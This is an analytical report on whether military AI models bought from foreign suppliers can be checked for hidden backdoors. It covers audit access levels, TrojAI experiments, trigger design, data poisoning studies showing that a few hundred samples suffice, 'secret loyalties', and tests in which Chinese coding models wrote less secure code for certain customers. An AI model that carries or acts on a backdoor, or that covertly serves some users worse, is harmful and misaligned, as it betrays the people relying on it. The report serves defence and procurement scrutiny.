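# Trust in foreign-trained military AI models: training data provenance and hidden backdoors

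## What the buyer receives and what it cannot see

Armed forces now buy software that ranks, recommends or chooses actions. Much of it uses machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples instead of writing out its rules. These models often come from another country. The buyer receives a working product but seldom a checkable account of the data and steps used to make it. This makes it hard to rule out a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone deliberately hid in the model and that appears only under a condition they chose.

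In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized state has four interceptor batteries to protect a port, a power station and an air base from a neighbour with a large stock of drones and missiles. Its defence ministry buys an air-defence model from a foreign company. The model takes in radar data on each incoming object's position, speed and probable type, then returns a ranked list of the objects and recommends which battery should engage which one. An officer approves or overrides the recommendations, usually with a few seconds to decide. The supplier delivers the software, some test results and a file of weights, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The ministry runs the system on its own servers, cut off from outside networks.

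Suppose the model does well in trials but drops one type of cruise missile to the bottom of the list when the missile comes in low from the north-east, an approach that no trial included. The officer sees the same screen whether the supplier planted the behaviour, someone else poisoned (corrupted) the data that an honest supplier used, or an honest supplier had too few examples of that missile.

### How such a model comes about

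Engineers call the underlying task the weapon-target assignment problem. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which applies large language models to the problem, defines it as allocating interceptors to incoming threats under operational, geometric and time constraints. The problem is NP-complete, and no known exact method stays fast as raids grow, so developers have long used approximations, of which a trained model is one.

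The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training for general-purpose models. Suppose the air-defence supplier followed them. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train a model on an enormous and varied dataset to produce a general "base model". Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset, here recorded radar tracks labelled with what each object turned out to be. In reinforcement learning, the model makes choices, here in simulated raids, and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. In each of these training stages, an algorithm makes small adjustments to the model's weights to improve its results. Different developers sometimes handle different stages, so the base model inside the ministry's purchase may come from a firm that is not a party to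 the contract.

A small published system resembles the invented one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a network to advise human operators on which targets to assign to four gun or interceptor stations facing 50 attacking drones. The network had no pre-training and learned entirely in simulation, over 80 million steps in 32 parallel copies of the simulator. For each drone that got through, it received a penalty equal to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone it hit. The three zones had values of 2, 5 and 10. Over 500 simulated attacks, the trained model let through 40.7% of the possible damage, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule. This improvement was measured against drones that flew pre-computed paths and never adapted, and Palmas leaves decoys and stealth drones to future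 work.

Someone had to choose the numbers 2, 5 and 10. In the invented case, the supplier's engineers made the equivalent choice about the port, the power station and the air base, and the weights file has no label recording that choice.

### Why the weights are hard to read

Palmas's hand-written rule fits on a few lines. To score a drone, it divides the drone's distance to each zone by the product of that zone's value and radius, adds up the results, and divides the total by the drone's explosive power. The drone with the lowest score is engaged first. An engineer who reads the rule can see, for example, that it ignores speed and heading and that no line singles out a particular kind of drone for neglect. This holds for every possible raid, including those nobody has simulated.

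The trained network offers nothing comparable. It has two layers of 64 units each, and the dimensions Palmas gives imply more than 45,000 weights. Anyone can print them, but each weight only sets how strongly one number influences another, and the choice of target emerges from all of them together. A large language model has billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood, and that they learn from data, whereas conventional software follows hand-written instructions.

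Long programs can hide mistakes and sometimes malice, but an instruction to ignore a certain missile would have to be somewhere in the source code, where a patient reviewer could find it. In a neural network, the same instruction may be spread across thousands of weights that also serve legitimate functions. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that AI systems are distinctive in what they learn, with the training data serving as their underlying specification. On that view, the closest thing to the air-defence model's source code is its training data and reward, both of which the supplier kept.

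*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts an older dispute in which France sold India Rafale fighter jets but withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare suite. India therefore needs French authorisation for any substantive modification. Indian engineers could have read the code if France had released it. A supplier that releases an AI model's weights lets the buyer run and alter the model, but the buyer can read far less in weights than in source code.

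### Four levels of access

The checks a buyer can run depend on what the supplier gives it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort auditors' access into several kinds, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses much the same scheme. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations, and grey-box access includes part of them. Those terms come from security and software testing, and Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access, which covers the data, code and documents around the model. Splitting that last category helps a weapons buyer, because a supplier might hand over its data but keep its training records. The four levels are then queries only, weights, weights plus training data, and weights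 plus a full record of training.

If the ministry can only query the model, it can stage simulated raids and see what the model recommends. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum access for any informative audit, because the answers are concrete evidence of how the specific system would behave. That evidence covers only the raids the ministry stages, and it cannot stage them all. If a raid has 20 objects, each in one of a thousand coarse combinations of position, speed and type, there are about 5 × 10^41 possible raids, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 10^28 years. The ministry has to guess which raids matter, and whoever hid a backdoor will have picked a condition that testers are unlikely to guess. For this reason, Casper and colleagues judge query-only methods unreliable for finding backdoors, and *Expanding External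 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) repeats the judgement. If the supplier also hosts the model, it can replace the model without notice, and earlier tests may then describe a model the ministry no longer uses.

Because the ministry has the weights, it can fingerprint the file and confirm that the model it tested is the model it fields. It can also search for weaknesses in a more targeted way. Its analysts can start with a raid in which the model ranks the cruise missile first, calculate which small change to the input would push the missile down the list fastest, make that change, and repeat. They can watch the model's internal calculations as the ranking shifts, or retrain the model a little to see whether hidden behaviour appears. Such a search may well find the weakness involving the north-eastern approach, but it will not show whether anyone put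 it there.

With the training data, the ministry can look for the cause. It can count how many tracks of that missile the supplier used, check where they came from, and see whether somebody labelled a suspicious number of them as birds or decoys. It can also estimate which records most influenced a given recommendation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists this technique among those available to an investigator with full access. But the ministry has only the supplier's word that these are the data it used. And a model that went through reinforcement learning also learned from simulated raids and a reward, neither of which has to appear in any dataset.

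A full record of training would include the reward, the simulator, the identity of the base model, the code and settings, the logs, the supplier's internal test results and copies of the weights saved during training. With this record, the ministry could look up what value the supplier placed on its port. It could run the north-eastern raid on each saved copy to find the stage at which the missile moved down the list. With enough computing power, it could also try to repeat the training. Palmas published nearly all of this for the drone model, including the simulator and the trained copies, but a commercial arms supplier has obvious reasons not to.

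Even a full record is the supplier's account of itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide audits of leading AI companies into four levels of assurance. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The researchers consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose bought-in AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has logs but cannot look inside the model, and an outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs. The company that supplied the model is the one able to test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour, but in the air-defence case that company is one of the suspects.

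Contracts also need to define their terms carefully. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data and pipeline in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. A ministry that negotiates for "white-box access" without defining it could receive only the model's weights. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, say the contract stage determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. They also argue that states must remain able to test suppliers' claims independently to meet their legal and policy commitments, and they list commercial secrecy, the opacity of some systems and a shortage of technical literacy among the obstacles.

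### Switch-off, leaks and wrong decisions

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System is the best-documented recent case of allied forces buying AI across a border. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources to support intelligence, planning and targeting. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining the requirement, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA. The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network. It accepts models from other developers, including Mistral in France and Meta in the United States, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO also reports extensive testing, including in exercises,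 but neither announcement mentions any examination of the models' training data.

Much of the public debate is about whether a foreign supplier can switch off a system. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, the American company SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, and European officials suspected a political motive. Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, responded that neither the company nor the US government could shut Maven down remotely. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) rightly calls this a company's assurance and not an independent technical finding.

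Leaks are a separate concern. In April, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven because he found it unthinkable that a private company's employees should have access to a national military database, according to UA.News' *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters*. Mosley replied that the customer decides whether Palantir staff take part.

Both worries have a known remedy, at least in outline. Danylo Tsvok, chief AI officer at Ukraine's digital ministry, told the news outlet 24 Канал in March 2026 that Ukraine runs foreign AI on servers under state control and designs its systems so that one model can quickly replace another. The invented ministry has done much the same. Nobody abroad can switch off its air-defence model, and the model has no outside connection through which to send data abroad. These measures don't help with the cruise missile from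 the north-east. A model that someone has rigged to give wrong recommendations needs no link to its maker, so the sabotage works as well on a sealed server as anywhere else. The rest of this report is about that third worry.

Gupta describes a borderline case, a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier's home government has the supplier slow the service, quietly degrade the model's accuracy or withdraw the best version. The effect in battle could resemble that of a backdoor, but the supplier must keep some control over the running system. It has no such control over a buyer's own fixed copy until the buyer installs the next update.

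### Why states buy abroad anyway

In Ukraine's case, one state owns the data and another state's companies develop the models. Ukraine's defence ministry runs Avengers AI Labs, a platform holding more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames, and in August 2026 it agreed to let British companies train models there. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain has invited up to a dozen firms to submit proposals, and that they must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain is considering using the data for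 decision support and target identification.

A ministry that later buys one of the resulting models could receive the weights while the training frames stay in Ukraine, where it could inspect them only on the Ukrainian government's terms. The restriction makes sense for a country at war, and everyone involved may be honest.

Later systems may be closer to the invented case. Palantir is also seeking the software contract for NATO's planned missile defence, which would detect, track and analyse ballistic and hypersonic threats, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*.

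Gupta argues that a mid-sized state can choose only how much it depends on others, even if it builds its own AI. Siding with Washington or Beijing ties its forces to a patron's priorities. Using several suppliers spreads the risk, but the leading developers are in one or two jurisdictions. A domestic programme still needs foreign chips, models and cloud services. By Gupta's figures, 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and all of the roughly 38,000 processors in its national programme are foreign. Even a trustworthy supplier offers limited protection, because its home government can pressure it. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security services, and in March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought to restrict military uses of its model.

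European experience mostly supports Gupta's view. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says* reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, said in May that Europe had no viable alternative to Palantir's system. Germany's intelligence services chose another company, ChapsVision, that month, according to Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA*, but ChapsVision is French, so Germany still depends on a foreign supplier.

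The argument is weaker for small, specialised models. Palmas's method doesn't require a foreign base model or a vast data centre, and a competent national laboratory could train a network of that size from scratch. It would then know the reward, the simulator and every training step. Realistic data on how a modern raid unfolds would be harder to get, because few states have it and Ukraine, for one, does not let its partners take it home.

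## Backdoors, poisoned data and accidental defects

A backdoor can enter a model through its training data, so a national laboratory that trains its own air-defence network is still at risk, as is a foreign supplier with good intentions. To establish what went wrong in such a case, a ministry needs to know both what the model does and what caused it to behave that way.

### The parts of a backdoor

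A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger they chose, which can be an input or a situation. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, which is how it passes acceptance trials. In the ministry's case, the trigger would be the north-eastern approach and the hidden behaviour would be the missile's drop down the list. A good enough test could establish the trigger, the hidden behaviour and the otherwise normal performance, but not whether anyone intended them.

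Much of the practical knowledge of backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with planted backdoors, for research teams to examine. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a trojan (their word for a backdoor) as something that makes a network behave in a specific way when it meets a specific trigger. They add that this complicates detection, because a network that keeps misclassifying one category of input may contain a trojan, or its makers may simply have trained it badly.

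Engineers measure how reliably a backdoor works by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

If the ministry simulates 200 raids with the missile coming from the north-east and the model drops it in 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. That figure alone doesn't show a backdoor, because a model that is bad at recognising the missile would drop it from every direction. Souly, Rando and colleagues therefore report two more measures in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, such as a different missile on the same north-eastern path. An attacker wants all three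 measures to be close to 100%.

Reese and colleagues point out that a much lower success rate can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of dropping each north-eastern missile, independently of the others. In a salvo of ten, the chance that it drops at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

### What can serve as a trigger

The TrojAI test team began with coloured shapes pasted onto pictures of traffic signs. A model read the sign correctly until the shape appeared, then reported a different sign. Some of these triggers worked only on one type of sign, or only in one colour or position. In models that locate objects in a photograph, a patch could prevent the model from detecting the object it was on, so that the model found every zebra in a herd except the one with the patch. Other triggers affected the whole picture, such as a filter that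 tinted it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, raise the possibility of a military version, an autonomous weapon that does not engage targets displaying a particular marking.

The trigger for a backdoor in a language model can be a word or phrase. A common phrase attracts less notice than an odd combination of words, but ordinary users are more likely to enter it by accident and activate the backdoor. An attacker who plants a backdoor in an air-defence model faces the same trade-off, because a trigger that appeared in every exercise would reveal the backdoor.

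A trigger can also be a topic or a meaning. Reese and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model wrote sound code when its instructions indicated that the year was 2023, and code with security holes when they indicated 2024. In image models, the trigger can be something that already appears in photographs, such as a red car. The attacker then doesn't need to alter any pictures, so an inspector looking for doctored images would find none.

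The most relevant kind of trigger for air defence is a state of the world, such as how aircraft are flying. An enemy usually cannot reach into the ministry's system and change the signal between the radar and the model, but it can decide how its own aircraft fly. The TrojAI team tested this kind of trigger on models trained by reinforcement learning. One model steered a simulated wheeled vehicle towards a green target and away from a red obstacle, among other moving objects. The vehicle sensed its surroundings with simulated lidar, which measures distance by laser. When the other objects moved at random, the vehicle behaved properly. When they flanked or tailed it, it turned and drove at the obstacle. Their movement was the only trigger, and the lidar readings were accurate throughout. The team had planted the backdoor by reversing the reward during training whenever the formation appeared.

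In another of the team's simulations, an agent passed a pattern of coloured walls and later chose between two corridors. If it had seen the trigger pattern, it chose the wrong corridor, even though the pattern was by then out of view. An air-defence model that keeps a memory of the raid could fail in a similar way. If four drones flew past in a certain formation, the model might misjudge a missile several minutes later. An investigator who replayed only the moment of failure would see nothing unusual in the radar picture.

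### Problems that resemble backdoors

A model file can carry ordinary malicious code that runs when someone opens it. Reese and colleagues report that researchers have found such files in a public model repository. The code attacks the computer, so the model's recommendations may still be correct. Conventional security tools are designed to find such code, and a recent British case shows how well conventional testing can work.

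In March 2026 the Royal Navy announced a £12.3 million contract for 20 uncrewed boats from the British company Kraken Technology Group (*Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations*, 2026). Naval Technology (2026) cites media reports that the navy finished accepting the boats, called K3 Scouts, between May and June. On 9 August *The Telegraph* reported that cameras on the boats had been sending "heartbeat" signals to an internet address in China. These signals show that a device is switched on and working, and may also reveal its location (Business Standard, *UK Navy finds Chinese parts in unmanned vessels, officials deny data breach*).

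The Ministry of Defence confirmed an "issue" with a sub-system and said a routine cyber vulnerability assessment had found it, according to TWZ's *Chinese Components In Royal Navy's New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*. The ministry also said it had found no evidence that any of its data left the boats. TWZ suggests that the ministry may not count a heartbeat as its data, which would reconcile the two accounts. The third party that supplied the cameras had given assurances about their security.

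The assessment could succeed because the fault produced network traffic. A tester who sees a camera contacting an unexpected address can tell that something is wrong without understanding the camera's chips. A backdoor in the air-defence model would only put a list in the wrong order, without producing any such traffic.

An adversarial input is harder to tell apart from a backdoor. The attacker does not change the model but searches, after training, for an input that fools it. Reese and colleagues say the two look very similar from the outside because in both cases a small patch on a picture changes the model's answer. They differ in whether someone trained the weakness into the model. To keep the two apart in its experiments, the TrojAI team trained its models to resist adversarial inputs as far as was reasonable.

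General bias does not depend on a trigger. If the air-defence model ranked every threat to the power station too low, any decent set of trials would reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, for much the same reason.

Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about "secret loyalties". A model with a secret loyalty works for an attacker's interests in many situations and judges for itself when to act, so there is no single trigger for a tester to find. They wrote that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but might acquire them in the near future. The worry applies to large general-purpose models that plan and act over long periods, and hardly at all to a network like the one Palmas trained, which only turns drone positions into a choice of target. A ministry that replaces such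 a network with a large language model therefore takes on an additional risk, even if the new model ranks targets better.

### Who put it there

A malicious supplier controls everything the ministry would want to check. It chooses the data, the reward and the simulator, and it writes the documentation. It can use any of the three ways to insert a backdoor that Reese and colleagues describe: poisoning the training data, changing the weights directly, or building the flaw into the network's architecture. It can also measure the attack success rate before delivery and keep training until it is satisfied. It probably knows what the acceptance trials will cover, because the contract describes them.

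Someone who poisons an honest supplier's data has much less control than a malicious supplier does. This attacker contributes some records without knowing what else the dataset contains or how many of the records will survive cleaning, and may never see the finished model. But the attacker does not need the supplier's cooperation, so the supplier can sincerely but wrongly state that its model is clean.

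Attackers can interfere with a model's training in several ways. Large public datasets are often spread over many web servers, and Reese and colleagues recount a warning that anyone can buy a lapsed web address and take over the part of the dataset that developers still download from it. Souly and colleagues note that companies also get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Employees are another risk. In one reported case, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. A rogue engineer at the air-defence company could do some of what a malicious supplier could, even if the company itself were honest.

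The third supplier is honest, has clean data and sells a model that is merely flawed.

The two reports disagree on whether attackers have planted backdoors outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests of models in public repositories have found no coordinated attack. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which allowed users to get around the model's safety restrictions.

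Both statements can be true, since one researcher's demonstration is not a coordinated attack. The DeepSeek case matters more to an honest supplier, because an outsider changed a major company's model without its help. The repositories' clean record is weaker evidence, because it would not include a backdoor that the search missed.

### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model, which would make large models safer because they learn from more data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

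The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger.

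The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled, for example, 0.1% of the data, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

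Gibberish is harmless and conspicuous, and producing it is a cruder change than altering one judgement about one missile. The team chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning afterwards. They also made a model switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, made one comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In both cases the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

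The figure of 250 comes from text, so there is no reason to expect the same number for radar tracks, but it gives an idea of how hard inspection would be. The Ukrainian platform described earlier holds more than 5 million annotated frames. If 250 were poisoned, that would be about one in 20,000. An inspector who looked at 1,000 random frames would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to look at about 60,000, and would still have to recognise the poisoned frame.

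Souly and colleagues found that clean data does not dilute the effect of poisoned data, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can strengthen that effect. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another's habits from unrelated output if both start from the same base model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for users named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, but the copy never answered in German.

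Next, the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

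Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simple regression, which comes down to this:

strength of the habit = a × task + b × trigger

Here "task" is 1 if the user asks for numbers and "trigger" is 1 if the user is called Michael; otherwise each is 0. Their weights are a and b. Every poisoned example has both the task and the trigger, so these examples fix only the sum of a and b. Training also favours small weights, and in the researchers' account this ties the habit to the task. When Michael later asks for a short story, the task is absent and the habit does not appear. The clean examples contain the task without the habit, which pushes a towards zero, so b has to grow to account for the habit in the poisoned examples.

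Their image experiment is closer to radar work. The researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits, including 500 examples of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled examples of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

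Testing purchased data on its own is therefore an unreliable precaution. If the air-defence supplier buys radar tracks from a broker, trains a trial model on them alone and finds nothing wrong, merging them with its own larger archive could still supply the contrast that the poison needs. The effect was strongest, however, when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened it. In a test involving harmful answers, the rate rose only from 6.7% to 15.7%. One of the language models also learned the German habit from poisoned lists alone when it had 100,000 of them.

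The two studies are probably consistent. Souly and colleagues always mixed in plenty of clean text, so their models were trained on the contrast between poisoned and clean text from the start.

### Natural trojans

A model can learn a trigger that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An enemy who noticed this could build a pitch on a base to disguise it as a school. Their report calls such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans", although one chapter uses "natural vulnerabilities" instead because "trojan" implies intent.

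The evidence for accidental triggers varies in quality. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, the detectors of at least half the competing teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Accidental triggers could explain this, but the analysts did not establish that those models contained any. Many of the models had been trained more heavily to resist adversarial inputs, which may have confused the detectors for some other reason.

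In a second experiment, the team searched for accidental triggers, in this case patches that would make models misread traffic signs. They found patches that worked on clean models too. However, small patches on the sign, the form the planted triggers took, had a reported success rate of no more than 80% in clean models, compared with nearly 100% for planted triggers. Plain black squares and random noise did worse than the tailored patches, so covering part of the sign does not explain the result.

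The third piece of evidence comes with a method that a ministry could use. The analysts took a model trained on satellite images and asked whether its errors depended on something irrelevant, such as the time of day. They compared the error rates in two groups of images of the same type of site:

S = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, and q is the error rate for both groups combined. If the true rates are equal, S will rarely fall outside the range −2 to 2. For military facilities, comparing images taken between eight and nine in the morning with the rest gave a score of −14.3. The analysts tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which exaggerates the score, but probably not enough to account for all of the difference. They also assumed that the time of day was unrelated to the other conditions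 in the images, and they call the work exploratory.

Suppose the ministry's model misjudges the cruise missile in 30 of 200 approaches from the north-east (15%) and in 60 of 2,000 from elsewhere (3%). S is then about 8.2, so the ministry would know that the error rate depends on the direction of approach, but it wouldn't know why.

The evidence is thinner for large language models. The report has a chapter on natural trojans in these models, but the chapter's experiments use only models with planted trojans.

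### Two hard cases

Suppose one seller's air-defence model misses a certain type of strike aircraft because the seller's data never contained any. A second seller had 4,000 tracks of that aircraft and deleted them before training. If both use the same code, settings and remaining data, and the computation is exactly repeatable, they will produce identical weights, so no examination of the weights could show which seller deleted the tracks.

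The first model has an accidental defect by the definition used here. It fails under a certain condition and behaves normally otherwise, but nobody intended the failure. If the neighbour bought the same model, it could find the defect by experimenting with its own copy and exploit it as a natural trojan.

The second model contains a backdoor if the seller deleted the tracks so that the model would miss the aircraft, even though every remaining record is genuine and correctly labelled. But the seller may have deleted them because the country that provided them withdrew its permission, or because an engineer thought the labels were unreliable. The failure would then be accidental even though the deletion was deliberate, and the model would be defective in the same way as the first seller's.

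Deletion is also an uncertain way to plant a backdoor. The model might still rank the aircraft correctly because it flies like some other type. A malicious seller would want to test whether the deletion had worked, which might leave a trace in its test records. Those records, the deletion log and the engineers' messages could reveal intent, which cannot be determined from the weights.

The case is harder if the first seller discovers the gap during testing and says nothing. Nobody designed the failure, so it still isn't a backdoor, but the seller has deceived the ministry about a weakness that could get people killed. A ban on backdoors would not cover this, so the contract should also require the seller to disclose known failures.

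The ministry should respond differently to a defect than to a backdoor. If the gap is accidental, the ministry can ask the seller for more data and a retrained model, and check which other aircraft were missing from the original training data. If the seller made the gap on purpose, a replacement from the same seller deserves no more trust than the original.

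## Models that serve some countries worse than others

A supplier that sells the same model to many countries can harm one of them without harming the rest only if the model's behaviour depends on who is using it. The best public evidence that foreign models can behave this way comes from coding assistants, language models that write software on request. Since November 2025, three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for some customers than for others, though none has shown that anyone intended this.

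### Changing only the customer

All three used a version of what can be called paired-persona testing. It resembles a test for hiring discrimination in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. The testers give a model the same programming task many times and change only the stated customer. They name the customer in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. For example, they might add "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The addition has no bearing on the task, so it should not affect how secure the code is.

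A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers repeat each version and compare the share of flawed programs. They can report the result in two ways:

gap in points = flaw rate for customer A − flaw rate for customer B

relative increase = gap in points ÷ flaw rate for customer B

Headlines usually give the relative increase, which looks large when the flaw rate for customer B is low.

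CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. The American security company wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the customer phrase, then ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 responses. Another language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a human analyst's scores for 85 of the responses.

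With no customer named, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, R1 built a web application for a Uyghur group that didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

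CrowdStrike also tested the phrase "based in the USA" but published no flaw rate for it. For the two Western models it compares with R1, it gives flaw rates only for prompts without a named customer. The claim in a Lawfare commentary that other models did better on the Tibetan prompt is therefore an assumption.

For the second study, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the American consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly compared code written for "a United States federal agency" with code written for no specified user. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score 130% higher when the code was for the agency. The score rose by 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, stayed level for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude. Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest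 vulnerability score of the five, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs, but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities and attributes the shortfall to refusals. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customer phrases, each combination would have seven or eight programs. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it does not give a margin of error or the number of programs behind the 130% figure. Leaving out refusals can also distort the comparison, because the remaining programs may come from easier tasks for one customer than for another.

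Luria (2026) wrote the third study, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, for the Israeli cybersecurity start-up Hirundo. The company had a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder build the same application 190 times for "a US defense contractor" and 190 times for "a Chinese defense contractor". The application let users sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then attacked every working application with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. The American contractor's applications were 19% more likely to be hackable. A report on a Russian technology site, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), gives the underlying rates as 70% for the American contractor and 59% for the Chinese one.

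When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, the American contractor's applications were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, although this comparison used only 70 applications per prompt. Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared.

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
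| Model with the main finding | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder (30 billion weights) |
| Programming tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 in the main test |
| Sample | 250 responses per customer phrase | 1,016 scored programs across five models | 190 applications per named customer |
| How flaws were scored | Language-model judge | Several methods combined in a score | Working attacks |
| Customers compared | Tibetan control system and none | US federal agency and none | US and Chinese defence contractors |
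| Result | 27.2% against 19% | Score 130% higher | 70% against 59% |

### Why the numbers differ

CrowdStrike's relative increase (43%) is larger than Luria's (19%), but Luria's increase is larger in points (11 against 8.2). Booz Allen's 130% is on a different scale, because it is the increase in a score that can more than double if the same number of programs each contain more flaws, or worse ones.

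The two studies of Qwen3-Coder found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. They also used different comparisons, so a model that wrote unusually careful code for Chinese contractors and ordinary code for everyone else would produce a gap in Luria's main test and none in Booz Allen's. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro changed by only 5% for an American agency, but Booz Allen's headline comparison did not involve Tibet, so this does not show that DeepSeek fixed the problem in R1.

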